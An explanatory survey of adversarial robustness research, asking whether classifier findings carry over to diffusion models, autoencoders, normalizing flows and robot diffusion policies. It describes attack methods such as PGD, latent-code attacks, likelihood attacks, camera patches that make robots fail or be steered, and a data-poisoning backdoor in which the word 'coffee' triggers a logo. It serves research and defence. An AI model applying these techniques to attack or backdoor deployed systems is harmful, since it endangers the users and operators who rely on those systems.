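# Do adversarial robustness findings for image classifiers carry over to diffusion models and other non-language generative models?

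## What was found about image classifiers, and how image generators differ

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model make a mistake. In the standard case, an attacker alters every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small for people to notice, and a network that labelled the picture "horse" now labels it "ship". Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2013, and much of the research since has been on image classifiers, networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list.

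That research produced a handful of findings that most people in the field accept:

- Very small changes are enough to fool an ordinary classifier, and an attacker who can read its weights finds them easily.
- A change made to fool one model often fools another, so an attacker can sometimes do without the weights.
- Adversarial training, which means training on attacked inputs, makes a classifier more robust but costs some accuracy on ordinary pictures.
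- Most other defences look strong until someone designs an attack with full knowledge of them.
- Randomized smoothing, a method that averages over random noise, comes with a mathematical guarantee, though only for limited changes.

Since about 2021, models that produce a picture from a written prompt have become common. GLIDE, DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion are all diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Findings about classifiers may not carry over to them, because a classifier has one correct answer for each picture, while a generator asked for "a dog on a beach" has millions of acceptable ones. It is also unclear whether the findings carry over to other models that neither label pictures nor write text, such as robot policies and models that make predictions from tables of data.

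### Why such small changes are enough

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the usual definition. For an image $x$ with correct label $c^*$, the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that meets two conditions:

$$\arg\max_{c} p(c \mid x+\delta) \neq c^* \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

The first condition is that the classifier's top choice for the changed image is a wrong label. The second is that the change is no larger than $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. Most work on images measures the change with the $L_\infty$ norm, which caps the change to each colour value separately. The usual cap for CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes, is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The $L_2$ norm instead caps the Euclidean length of the whole change,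 so an attacker may alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

A linear model is enough to show how changes of this size can matter. Take a colour image of 224×224 pixels, which has 224×224×3 = 150,528 input values between 0 and 1, and a score that multiplies each value by a weight and adds everything up. The attacker raises each input by 8/255 where its weight is positive and lowers it by 8/255 where the weight is negative. Every one of those changes pushes the score the same way. If the weights have an average absolute size of 0.01, the score moves by

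$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 47$$

Random changes have far less effect. If every weight has absolute size 0.01 and a coin toss decides the direction of each change, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.12. Deliberately chosen changes of the same size move it $\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or roughly 388, times as far. A classifier can therefore work well despite ordinary camera noise and still fail badly on noise of the same size that was designed to mislead it.

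Real networks aren't linear, but many behave almost linearly close to a given image. Salvatore and colleagues list this local linearity as one of several proposed explanations, along with the view that networks rely on predictive patterns people can't see. Their own explanation is geometric. They started from images of pure noise and adjusted the pixels until a network put more than 90% probability on a chosen class, then measured in how many independent directions the resulting images varied. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, they varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. If the set of images a network classifies as "cat" fills nearly the whole space, every picture of a dog lies close to it. Across 18 networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that robustness fell as this dimension rose. This is a correlation, and they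 derive a causal link only for a toy model in which the set is an ellipsoid, so why adversarial examples exist is still an open question. The linear and geometric explanations both depend on the number of inputs, which will matter for generators that compress the image first.

### Finding the perturbation, and training against it

An attacker who can read a model's weights and compute its gradients is making a white-box attack. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the update as

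$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal S}\big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}), y))\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier, $y$ the correct label and $L$ the loss, which grows as the classifier gets the label more wrong. The attack begins with a random perturbation inside the budget. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each input value, keeps only the sign, moves each value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result so that no value differs from the original by more than 8/255. (The attack is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss.) Typical settings are ten steps of 2/255. Four steps in the same direction move a value by 8/255, so a value can reach the limit before the attack ends. Clipping then keeps it from going further while the other values continue to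 change.

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the worst perturbation within the budget, which PGD approximates. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images. The formula assumes that the loss measures error, that the label $y$ stays correct while the image changes, and that the budget is meaningful. All three assumptions need re-examining when the model is a generator.

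Robustness is usually measured by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Nobody can try every perturbation in the budget, so in practice researchers measure accuracy under the attacks they have run. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this makes every published figure an upper bound, since a better attack may lower it. The leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and also records lower figures when somebody finds a stronger attack.

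Accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 has improved, but progress has slowed considerably. An ordinary network gets 94.78% of clean images right and 0.0% of attacked ones. The adversarially trained network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues published in 2018 gets 44.04% of attacked images right. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) reached 70.69% in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* by adding 50 million images from a diffusion model to the training set. On 2 April 2026, the 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues led the leaderboard with 73.71% on attacked images and 93.68% on clean ones. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) report 72.03% for their best model in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, with a higher clean accuracy of 95.13%.

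Papers on robust models rarely report how much clean accuracy the models lose relative to comparable undefended ones, so Bunzel (2026) collected the comparisons in *VanillaBench*. The 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench score on average 7.59 percentage points below ordinary networks of the same or a related architecture, and 12.01 points below the best ordinary model. The architecture-matched gap is 17.47 points for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 8.52 points for ImageNet at the smaller budget of 4/255. Bunzel often had to use a related architecture, but on CIFAR-10 the exact matches alone give nearly the same gap, 7.92 points. The averages also include many old models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 entries score 5.85 points below the best ordinary model, compared with 12.01 for all 98.

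Adversarial training also takes much more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that one training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as a regular step, and they used 300 million synthetic images to set their record. They fitted curves to results from networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters, and the curves predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90% however large the model and dataset become. Part of the reason seems to be that the attack sometimes changes the correct answer. In a small study with human participants, they estimated that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their original label, so people got them "wrong" too. The budget of 8/255 is meant to keep the correct label unchanged, but it sometimes fails to do so even for tiny photographs in ten classes.

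### Defences that failed, and one that comes with a proof

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it targets. Many defences have scored well against standard attacks and then failed against adaptive ones, usually because of gradient masking. A defence masks gradients when it makes them useless to the attacker, for example through randomness or a step with no derivative, while adversarial examples remain as close to the original inputs as before. PGD misses them because it relies on those gradients.

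Some defences listed on RobustBench score lower under other attacks than under AutoAttack. MeanSparse is an operation that flattens small variations inside a trained network. The record-holding network of Bartoldson and colleagues, with MeanSparse added, had an accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack that replaced the operation with a smooth substitute when computing gradients lowered this to 73.10%, slightly below the network's score without MeanSparse. Another defence, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer, fell from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40% under one run of a gradient-based attack and 30 restarts of Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Three other entries classify around 90% of clean images correctly but less than 0.3% of attacked ones.

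A transfer attack, which makes the adversarial example on one model and uses it against another, is a good way to expose gradient masking. A defence called Stable Neural ODE kept 71.28% robust accuracy when AutoAttack used the defended network's own gradients. Perturbations made on the unmasked network the defence was built on lowered that to 64.20%, below the 66.56% that the original network itself achieves. Perturbations from another network should not work better than the model's own if the model's gradients are reliable. Because the two networks are closely related, this case doesn't show how well examples transfer between unrelated models. Transfer across architectures is common but less dependable, especially when the attacker wants one particular wrong label.

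The leaderboard leaves out defences that depend on randomness or on an optimisation loop at test time. Huang and colleagues explain that adaptive attacks frequently break such defences, and that testing them properly takes more care and money. This rule is relevant to diffusion models because they are random by design and run a long loop for each image.

Randomized smoothing also uses randomness, but in a way that permits a proof. Instead of classifying $x$ once, the defender adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of it, classifies them all and takes the majority label. If the top label has probability $p_A$ under this noise and the runner-up $p_B$, then no change with an $L_2$ length below

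$$R = \tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the majority, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The reason is that shifting a broad cloud of noise slightly can't change by much how often the cloud lands in any region. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the radius is about 0.58. On a CIFAR-10 image that covers a change of at most 2.7/255 to every value at once, well short of the usual 8/255. More noise widens the radius and blurs the picture, which lowers accuracy, and every prediction takes many runs of the network.

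### How a diffusion model makes an image

Training begins by destroying images. Let $x_0$ be a picture and let $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_T$ be a schedule of small noise levels. At each step the procedure shrinks the image a little and adds a little Gaussian noise. Because sums of Gaussian noise are again Gaussian, one formula jumps directly to any step $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, I), \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\beta_s)$$

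The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ starts near 1, where $x_t$ is almost the original, and falls towards 0, where only noise remains.

The denoiser, usually a network of the type called U-Net, learns to undo this. In the account that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give of the procedure, each training step picks a random image, a random $t$ and fresh noise $\epsilon$, hands the network the noised image together with $t$, and penalises the squared error of its guess at the noise:

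$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E_{x_0,\epsilon,t}\big[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2\big]$$

This loss contains no label. It measures how well the network recovers the noise added to training pictures, and does not directly measure whether a finished image is right or wrong.

To generate, the model draws pure noise $x_T$ and works backwards. At each step the denoiser predicts the noise in $x_t$, the sampler subtracts a fraction of that prediction, and in the basic version it then adds back a smaller amount of fresh noise:

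$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\Big(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\Big) + \sigma_t z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal N(0, I)$$

In a diffusion model, the early denoising steps determine the layout and the later ones add texture. The original models took up to a thousand steps, and later samplers need around twenty. To get a gradient from the finished image back to the input, an attacker has to backpropagate through all of them, which is harder in practice than backpropagating through a classifier's single forward pass.

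A text-to-image model gives the denoiser a further input: a sequence of vectors that a text encoder has computed from the prompt. In Stable Diffusion the vectors enter through cross-attention. Each location in the image features computes a query and compares it with a key for each word piece of the prompt, and the closeness of the match decides how much of that word piece's information flows in. To strengthen the effect, most samplers use guidance. They run the denoiser with the prompt $c$ and again with an empty prompt, and exaggerate the difference:

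$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)\big)$$

A scale $s$ above 1 gives pictures that match the prompt more closely and vary less.

Generation can also start from an existing picture. SDEdit, which Chenlin Meng and colleagues published in 2021, adds noise to the picture up to some intermediate step and denoises from there. The more noise it adds, the less of the picture survives. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$, picture and noise have equal weights of about 0.71. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.05$, the picture's weight is 0.22 and the noise's is 0.97, so little more than the coarse composition survives. Denoising with a new prompt produces an edited picture, which is how Stable Diffusion's image-to-image mode works. Purification uses the same operation without intending to edit the picture, in the hope that the noise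 will mask an adversarial perturbation and the denoiser will then remove both.

The noise added in diffusion may not drown out an adversarial perturbation, even though the perturbation is small compared with the noise at any single pixel. Diffusion models usually scale brightness from −1 to 1, so a change of 8/255 becomes 0.063, and at $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$ it shrinks to 0.044, a sixteenth of the standard deviation of the noise. But as in the linear example, aimed changes add up in proportion to the number of inputs, while random ones add up only in proportion to its square root. Over the 786,432 values of a 512×512 colour image, an aimed perturbation of this size would outweigh the noise in a linear score by about 56 to 1. Experiments are needed to determine whether a real denoiser behaves anything like a linear score here.

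### GLIDE, DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion

The four models that later experiments use most, or use as reference points, differ in where their text vectors come from and what their denoisers work on.

OpenAI trained GLIDE's text encoder, a transformer, jointly with the denoiser. The denoiser works directly on pixels at 64×64 resolution, and another diffusion model enlarges the result. DALL-E 2, also from OpenAI, uses CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to place images near their captions in a shared vector space. CLIP's text encoder turns the prompt into a vector, a component called the prior converts that into the vector of a suitable image, and a decoder produces the picture from it by diffusion on pixels. The prior is also a small diffusion model, but it works on image vectors.

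Google's Imagen uses the text encoder of T5, a language model trained only on text, and keeps it frozen while the image part trains. Zhang and colleagues note that Google's researchers got better images with T5 than with CLIP's smaller text encoder. Imagen also runs diffusion on pixels and enlarges the image in stages. In Stable Diffusion, by contrast, an image encoder first compresses the picture to a small latent code, the diffusion runs entirely on that code, and a decoder turns the final code back into pixels.

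| Model | Text encoder | Diffusion runs on | Sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLIDE (2021) | own transformer, trained with the denoiser | pixels | 64×64, enlarged to 256×256 |
| DALL-E 2 (2022) | CLIP, followed by the prior | pixels | 64×64, enlarged to 256×256, then 1024×1024 |
| Imagen (2022) | frozen T5 | pixels | 64×64, enlarged to 256×256, then 1024×1024 |
| Stable Diffusion (2022, first versions) | frozen CLIP | latent code | 64×64×4 code, decoded to 512×512 |

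Unlike the pixel-space models, Stable Diffusion has an image encoder, which compresses the 786,432 values in an image into a code of 16,384, 48 times fewer. An attacker who perturbs a picture that a user wants to edit must either get the perturbation through the encoder to the denoiser or target the encoder alone.

Stable Diffusion's developers published its weights. OpenAI released only a smaller GLIDE trained on filtered data, and DALL-E 2 and Imagen stayed closed. White-box research needs a model's weights, so it concentrated on Stable Diffusion, which seven of the eight robustness papers tabulated by Zhang and colleagues test. A result for "diffusion models" is therefore very often a result for one latent diffusion model with one CLIP text encoder.

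### What counts as a failure

Zhang and colleagues collect two definitions of robustness for text-to-image models. In both, $x$ is now a prompt and the output is a whole distribution of images, $Pr(Y \mid X = x)$, since each run of the model draws new noise. The worst-case version looks for the prompt $x'$ that stays close to $x$ in meaning and shifts this distribution the most:

$$\max_{x' : d(x,x') \le \gamma} D\big(Pr(Y \mid X = x)\,\|\,Pr(Y \mid X = x')\big)$$

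It has the same form as the inner maximum of adversarial training, with a distance $D$ between sets of pictures in place of the loss and a distance $d$ in meaning in place of the pixel budget. The probabilistic version measures the share of randomly altered prompts that leave the distribution unchanged. Taken literally, this is very strict because hardly any two prompts give exactly the same distribution, so in practice a test can only check whether a finite sample of pictures shows a difference.

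Both definitions measure change, which isn't always failure. If a typing error in "a dog on a beach" yields different but perfectly good dogs on beaches, few users would complain. Researchers have therefore picked more concrete criteria, but the three described here measure different things, so their success rates can't be compared. In the attack of Zhuang and colleagues, as the survey describes it, success means that the text encoder's output has moved away from the original, and the search doesn't need to generate any images. Du and colleagues count a failure when a separate image classifier no longer finds the requested object. Liu and colleagues' method, RIATIG, looks for a prompt whose image is as similar as possible to a chosen image. To avoid detection, the prompt must differ from the original text by more than a set threshold, whereas a classifier attack limits how much the input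 can change.

Several measures of the output recur. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) passes a set of generated images and a set of reference images through a standard network, summarises each set of features by its mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and computes

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID means the generated images are statistically closer to real ones. When Bartoldson and colleagues raised the number of sampling steps of one generator from 5 to 20, its FID fell from 35.54 to 1.82. Small differences are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues describe images from an older model with an FID of 3.17 and a newer one with an FID of 1.97 as visually indistinguishable. FID also describes only whole sets of images and ignores the prompt, so a model that produced realistic dogs when asked for cats,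 and cats when asked for dogs, could still score very well.

Researchers commonly measure how well an image matches its prompt with the CLIP score, the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the text. If the model under attack also uses CLIP as its text encoder, a perturbation that misleads the encoder might also distort the score. Using a separate classifier or object detector avoids part of that problem, but these models have adversarial weaknesses of their own. For image editing, papers often measure how much the attack changes the output by comparing the results for the clean and attacked inputs pixel by pixel (PSNR), by local structure (SSIM) or by the features of a trained network (LPIPS). Human judgement remains the reference, but it is expensive.

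The attacker also has more than one way in:

- The input picture, in editing. Here the pixel budget carries over unchanged, because a person can still compare the two pictures.
- The prompt. Text comes in discrete pieces and has no small norm ball around it. One changed letter may be invisible to a hurried reader and a changed "not" may reverse the request, and Zhang and colleagues name this difficulty of measuring distance in text as the main obstacle to a rigorous definition.
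- The starting noise. Any draw from the Gaussian is a legitimate input, so the attacker hardly needs a budget. But most users never choose their noise, and an attack through it needs access that an outsider may not have.
- The training data. In a backdoor attack someone plants altered examples, and the model later reacts to a trigger. Zhang and colleagues describe one by Vice and colleagues in which the ordinary word "coffee" made the model draw the Starbucks logo. A limit on the change to each input tells little here; what counts is how many examples the attacker can place.

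Random sampling complicates all of these. A classifier normally returns the same label for the same image every time, so one wrong label is enough to show that an attack worked. A generator will sometimes omit the dog even without an attack, so an attack has to raise the rate of such failures. If an ordinary prompt fails 10% of the time, a test with 20 images has a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points and could easily miss a true doubling of the failure rate. With 500 images, the standard error is 1.3 points. Researchers can instead fix the random seed and compare pictures in pairs, which removes most of the random variation, but then the attack may work only for that seed. An attacker who can't control the seed has to optimise the average over many draws, which takes many times the computation.

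This also makes failed attacks weaker evidence of robustness. Zhang and colleagues observe that robustness research has focused on the text encoder and neglected the diffusion process, and they suspect that gradients fade over the hundreds of denoising steps. In a classifier, fading gradients would immediately suggest gradient masking. A diffusion model that withstands PGD deserves the same suspicion until someone has tried an attack designed for that model.

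## Autoencoders, normalizing flows and robot policies

Researchers began attacking generative models in 2016, several years before text-to-image diffusion models became common. The first targets were autoencoders, which compress a picture and rebuild it. Later work attacked normalizing flows, which assign every picture a probability density, and robot policies that use diffusion to plan movements. The effect of an attack is easier to judge on these models than on a text-to-image model, because researchers can compare an autoencoder's output with the original picture, read the density a flow assigns, or check whether a robot finished its task.

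### The latent attack on autoencoders

Stable Diffusion's image encoder and decoder together form a variational autoencoder (VAE). Where an ordinary autoencoder computes a single code $z$ for a picture $x$, a VAE's encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each number in the code, and the decoder works from a random draw from that Gaussian. Training maximises

$$\mathbb E_{q(z\mid x)}[\log p(x\mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

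The first term rewards faithful reconstruction. The second penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the code distribution $q(z\mid x)$ and a standard normal $p(z)$. Because of this term, decoding a code drawn from the standard normal gives a plausible new picture.

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, tried to alter a picture slightly so that the autoencoder would rebuild a completely different one. Pushing the decoder's output towards the target picture only blurred the reconstruction. They then aimed at the code instead:

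$$\min_{d}\; \Delta(z_a, z_t) + C\,\|d\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad L \le x+d \le U,\quad z_a = \mathrm{encoder}(x+d)$$

Here $d$ is the change to the picture, $z_t$ is the code of the target picture, and $L$ and $U$ keep pixels within their valid range. For VAEs, $\Delta$ is the KL divergence between the two codes' Gaussians. The attack has no fixed perturbation budget and instead penalizes distortion with weight $C$. Because a reconstruction can resemble the target more or less closely, there is no natural threshold for choosing $C$. Tabacof and colleagues therefore tried 100 values of $C$ on each of 25 pairs of pictures, from MNIST (handwritten digits) and from SVHN (photographed house numbers).

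Distortions of the size that fools a classifier barely changed the autoencoders' reconstructions. As the distortion grew, the reconstruction approached the target roughly in proportion, until the distorted input's code matched the target's. House numbers were much easier to attack than handwritten digits, and VAEs were slightly more resistant than ordinary autoencoders. Tabacof and colleagues found the same proportionality in classifiers' raw scores, before conversion to probabilities. But a classifier's label flips abruptly when one score overtakes another, and autoencoders have no such threshold.

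Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, were more successful. They compared three attacks, mainly on a VAE trained with an extra network that pushes it towards sharper pictures:

- Train a classifier on the codes and fool that classifier.
- Make the reconstruction match the target's reconstruction.
- Make the code match the target's code, as in the latent attack above.

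The first attack treats the problem as classification, and its result is misleading. On MNIST, it made the classifier output the attacker's chosen digit almost every time, but when that digit was a 4, none of the reconstructions counted as a 4 and most looked like a 5.

On SVHN, about 85 of 100 reconstructions from the latent attack looked like convincing zeros, compared with about 5 of 100 when the attack targeted the reconstruction. The latent attack was also faster because it doesn't run the decoder at every step. It took 242 seconds per thousand examples, compared with 895. On photographs of faces, targeting the reconstruction worked slightly better.

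Kos and colleagues measured attack success on digits by re-encoding each reconstruction and classifying the resulting code, which can give misleading results. The success rate was 0% for every starting digit when the target was the code of one particular 8, but ranged from 12% to 100% when the target was the average code of all 8s. Zeros attacked towards the single 8 were still labelled 0, so that 8 probably reconstructs as something the classifier labels 0. The attack may therefore have matched the target code well despite the 0% success rate.

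These perturbations were also larger than those in classifier research. The latent attack changed SVHN pixels by about 13/255 on average (root mean square) and face pixels by about 22/255, above the usual cap of 8/255. Kos and colleagues inspected twelve attacked house numbers and found that two looked like zeros to a person and two more could be read as either digit.

Autoencoders may look robust partly because the attacks were weak. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (2025) reports that some layers have near-zero singular values, so they almost erase certain directions and shrink the gradients an attacker needs. Its proposed attack restores those gradients. The effect resembles gradient masking, but it arises without a deliberate defence. If it also applies to the small autoencoders of 2016, the proportional trade-off is partly a result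 of the attack, not only of the model.

More recent work also drops the target picture. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes an attack that pushes the code as far as possible from the original within a fixed budget:

$$\max_{\eta}\;\|\mathcal E(x)-\mathcal E(x+\eta)\|_2$$

Kos and colleagues tried a version without a budget, which usually failed because the distance can grow without limit. The 2026 attack is meant to make pictures reconstruct badly, to mislead detectors that use reconstruction error to recognise AI-made images. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) describes a defence that adversarially trains Stable Diffusion's autoencoder on 100,000 images, with ten PGD steps and a budget of 8/255. These attack settings are close to those for CIFAR-10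 classifiers, although the training uses no labels.

### Attacking a likelihood

A normalizing flow is an invertible network $g$ that turns a picture into a vector $z$ of the same size. Training makes these vectors follow a standard normal distribution, and running the network backwards from a random draw gives a new picture. Since nothing is lost on the way, the model can compute the density of any picture exactly:

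$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(g(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial g(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term measures how typical the vector is, and the second corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes space around $x$. A VAE gives only a lower bound on this likelihood. Exact likelihoods are useful for spotting anomalies, such as an unusual medical scan, because a detector can flag inputs with low likelihood.

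In *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019) ran PGD with the log-likelihood in place of the classification loss. One attack lowers the likelihood of an ordinary picture, and the other raises the likelihood of random noise to that of a real picture. Neither attack uses labels, and the model fails when its score disagrees with what a person sees.

The table gives average scores for GLOW, a well-known flow, on CIFAR-10 pictures under the first attack. Scores are in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of input values, so a lower score means a higher likelihood. Hybrid training mixes clean and attacked pictures equally.

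| Largest change per value | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Hybrid training |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| 1/255 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| 2/255 | 14 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4/255 | 320 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 8/255 | 2,000,000 | 5.8 | 5.9 |

The rise from 3.4 to 6.3 bits per value totals about 8,900 bits over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, so a change of one brightness step divides the density by about $2^{8900}$. On faces, an attack at 8/255 raised the score of RealNVP, an older flow, from 2.9 to 24.9, while random noise of the same size raised it only to 5.8. The second attack also worked. At 8/255, GLOW's scores for altered noise were about as good as its scores for real pictures.

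The simplest flow, a linear one that fits a single Gaussian to the data, helps explain this sensitivity. For an image at the mean, the most damaging perturbation points in the direction in which the training data vary least. If the variance in that direction is $\lambda_{\min}$, a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ lowers the log-likelihood by $\epsilon^2/(2\lambda_{\min})$. For example, if the standard deviation there is 0.01, a perturbation of length 0.1 covers ten standard deviations and lowers the log-likelihood by 50.

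Adversarial training widens the Gaussian. When the variance is equal in all directions, each round multiplies it by a constant above 1 and leaves the mean unchanged. A wider Gaussian is flatter, so perturbations matter less, but it also gives real data a lower density. In ten dimensions, with unit variance and a perturbation of length 1, the formulas of Pope and colleagues give an initial attack loss of 3.6 units. After one round, the attack loss is 2.1 units, but clean data has lost 0.6. After three rounds, the attack loss is 0.7 units, but clean data has lost 4.1, more than the initial attack loss.

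The trade-off between robustness and clean performance carries over to flows, although hybrid training reduced it considerably. On CIFAR-10, the clean score worsened by 0.2 bits per dimension with hybrid training and by 1.3 with purely adversarial training. On bedroom photographs, it worsened by 0.5 and 2.0, respectively. Pope and colleagues remark that the same hybrid approach had failed for classifiers.

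The defence may not hold against other attacks. The robust models were trained against ten-step attacks, but on the undefended RealNVP, ten steps raised the face score only to 14.3, while fifty raised it to 24.9. A convincing test would need longer and more varied attacks. In the linear theory, adversarial training also fails completely against a universal perturbation, one fixed change added to every picture, because retraining shifts the mean by that change and the attacker can then use it again.

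These attacks matter mainly where people rely on the likelihood a flow assigns, since generating pictures with a flow requires no input picture. *FlowGuard* (2026) uses a related kind of flow to protect an intrusion detector for energy systems from being copied, by flagging queries whose likelihood falls below that of legitimate traffic. An attacker would want to raise the likelihood of suspicious queries, as in the second attack on GLOW, but results on pictures can't show how easy that would be for network traffic. Likelihoods can also mislead without an attacker. Flows trained on CIFAR-10 may assign higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 pictures, a problem that *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) describes as rare in tabular data.

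### Making a robot fail

A diffusion policy learns to control a robot from human demonstrations. It works like a text-to-image model, except that it denoises a sequence of movements and the camera image takes the place of the prompt. The robot carries out the first few movements, takes a new image and plans again.

Chen, Xue and Chen (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, perturbed the camera image $I$. Instead of backpropagating through the whole denoising chain, they took a good movement sequence $\tau^*$, added noise $\epsilon_k$ for a random denoising step $k$, and looked for the perturbation that most disrupts the denoiser's prediction of that noise:

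$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 0.03}\; \mathbb E_{k,\epsilon_k}\big\|\epsilon_\theta(\tau^*+\epsilon_k,\,k,\,I+\delta)-\epsilon_k\big\|^2$$

The budget of 0.03 is just under 8/255. To steer the robot towards a particular movement, the attacker replaces $\tau^*$ with that movement and minimises the error.

Chen and colleagues attacked 20 published policies on six simulated tasks, with 50 trials for each attack. The table shows success rates for the five robot-arm tasks. The attacks shown had no target movement, and the policies had learned from skilled demonstrators. Each cell gives the transformer version first and the convolutional version second.

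| Task | No attack | Random noise | One fixed perturbation | New perturbation at each planning step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 80% / 100% | 62% / 100% |
| Move a can | 92% / 98% | 88% / 100% | 10% / 0% | 2% / 2% |
| Fit a square nut on a peg | 92% / 94% | 82% / 94% | 4% / 62% | 0% / 38% |
| Transport a hammer | 86% / 88% | 84% / 84% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 4% |
| Assemble a frame and hang a tool | 86% / 80% | 82% / 72% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

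Most of the drops are far larger than the standard error, which is about 7 points for a rate near 50% over 50 trials. The convolutional policy for lifting a block resisted every attack. A fixed perturbation is the more practical threat, since computing a new one took over a second on the researchers' machine and a real robot would keep moving during that time.

Attacking the final movements directly, through the whole chain, took about 70 seconds on the transformer policy for lifting and had no effect. The one-step attack took 1.8 seconds and lowered success to 62%. When the attacks aimed for a target movement, success was 52% under the full-chain attack and 2% under the one-step attack. The long chain made this policy look more robust than it was, but on a sixth task, pushing a T-shaped block, both attacks lowered the score equally.

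Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, compared diffusion policies with four other kinds of learned policy. They used one fixed perturbation per camera view and about twice the budget, 16/256. The diffusion policies' success rate fell from 100% to 47% on the lifting task, from 97% to 0% on the can task and from 96% to 1% on the nut task. One other method fell only from 76% to 69% on lifting, but it almost never completed the harder tasks even without an attack, so an attack could hardly lower its success rate on them.

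Perturbations also transferred between kinds of policy, but unevenly. On the nut task, a perturbation made on a diffusion policy lowered the success rate of a simple policy, which directly predicts movements, to 4%, compared with 64% under random noise. A perturbation made on the simple policy left the diffusion policy at 93%, close to its 96% under random noise. On the lifting task, perturbations hardly transferred to diffusion policies, even when they were made on another diffusion policy. All the policies use the same type of image encoder, so these results don't show how well attacks would transfer between policies with different encoders.

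An attacker without access to the camera feed can put a printed patch in the scene. Chen and colleagues placed a 6 cm patch on the simulated table, and the convolutional policy's success rate on the can task fell from 98% to 16%, compared with 90% with a patch of random noise. The transformer policy's success rate on the tool-hanging task fell to 2%, but a random patch also reduced it to 12%, so optimising the patch added little. None of these tests used a real robot. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) argues that flat patches work poorly when the viewpoint changes, especially when the camera is on the robot's wrist, and proposes a three-dimensional adversarial object.

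*DRIFT* (2026) extends patch attacks to larger robot policies that follow written instructions and use flow matching, a relative of diffusion that learns a direction from noise to data. The attack maximizes the difference in that direction between the clean and altered images. *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026) goes further by letting the attacker steer the robot in real time, using a keyboard to switch between several prepared patches inserted into the camera feed.

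### Is the encoder the weak part?

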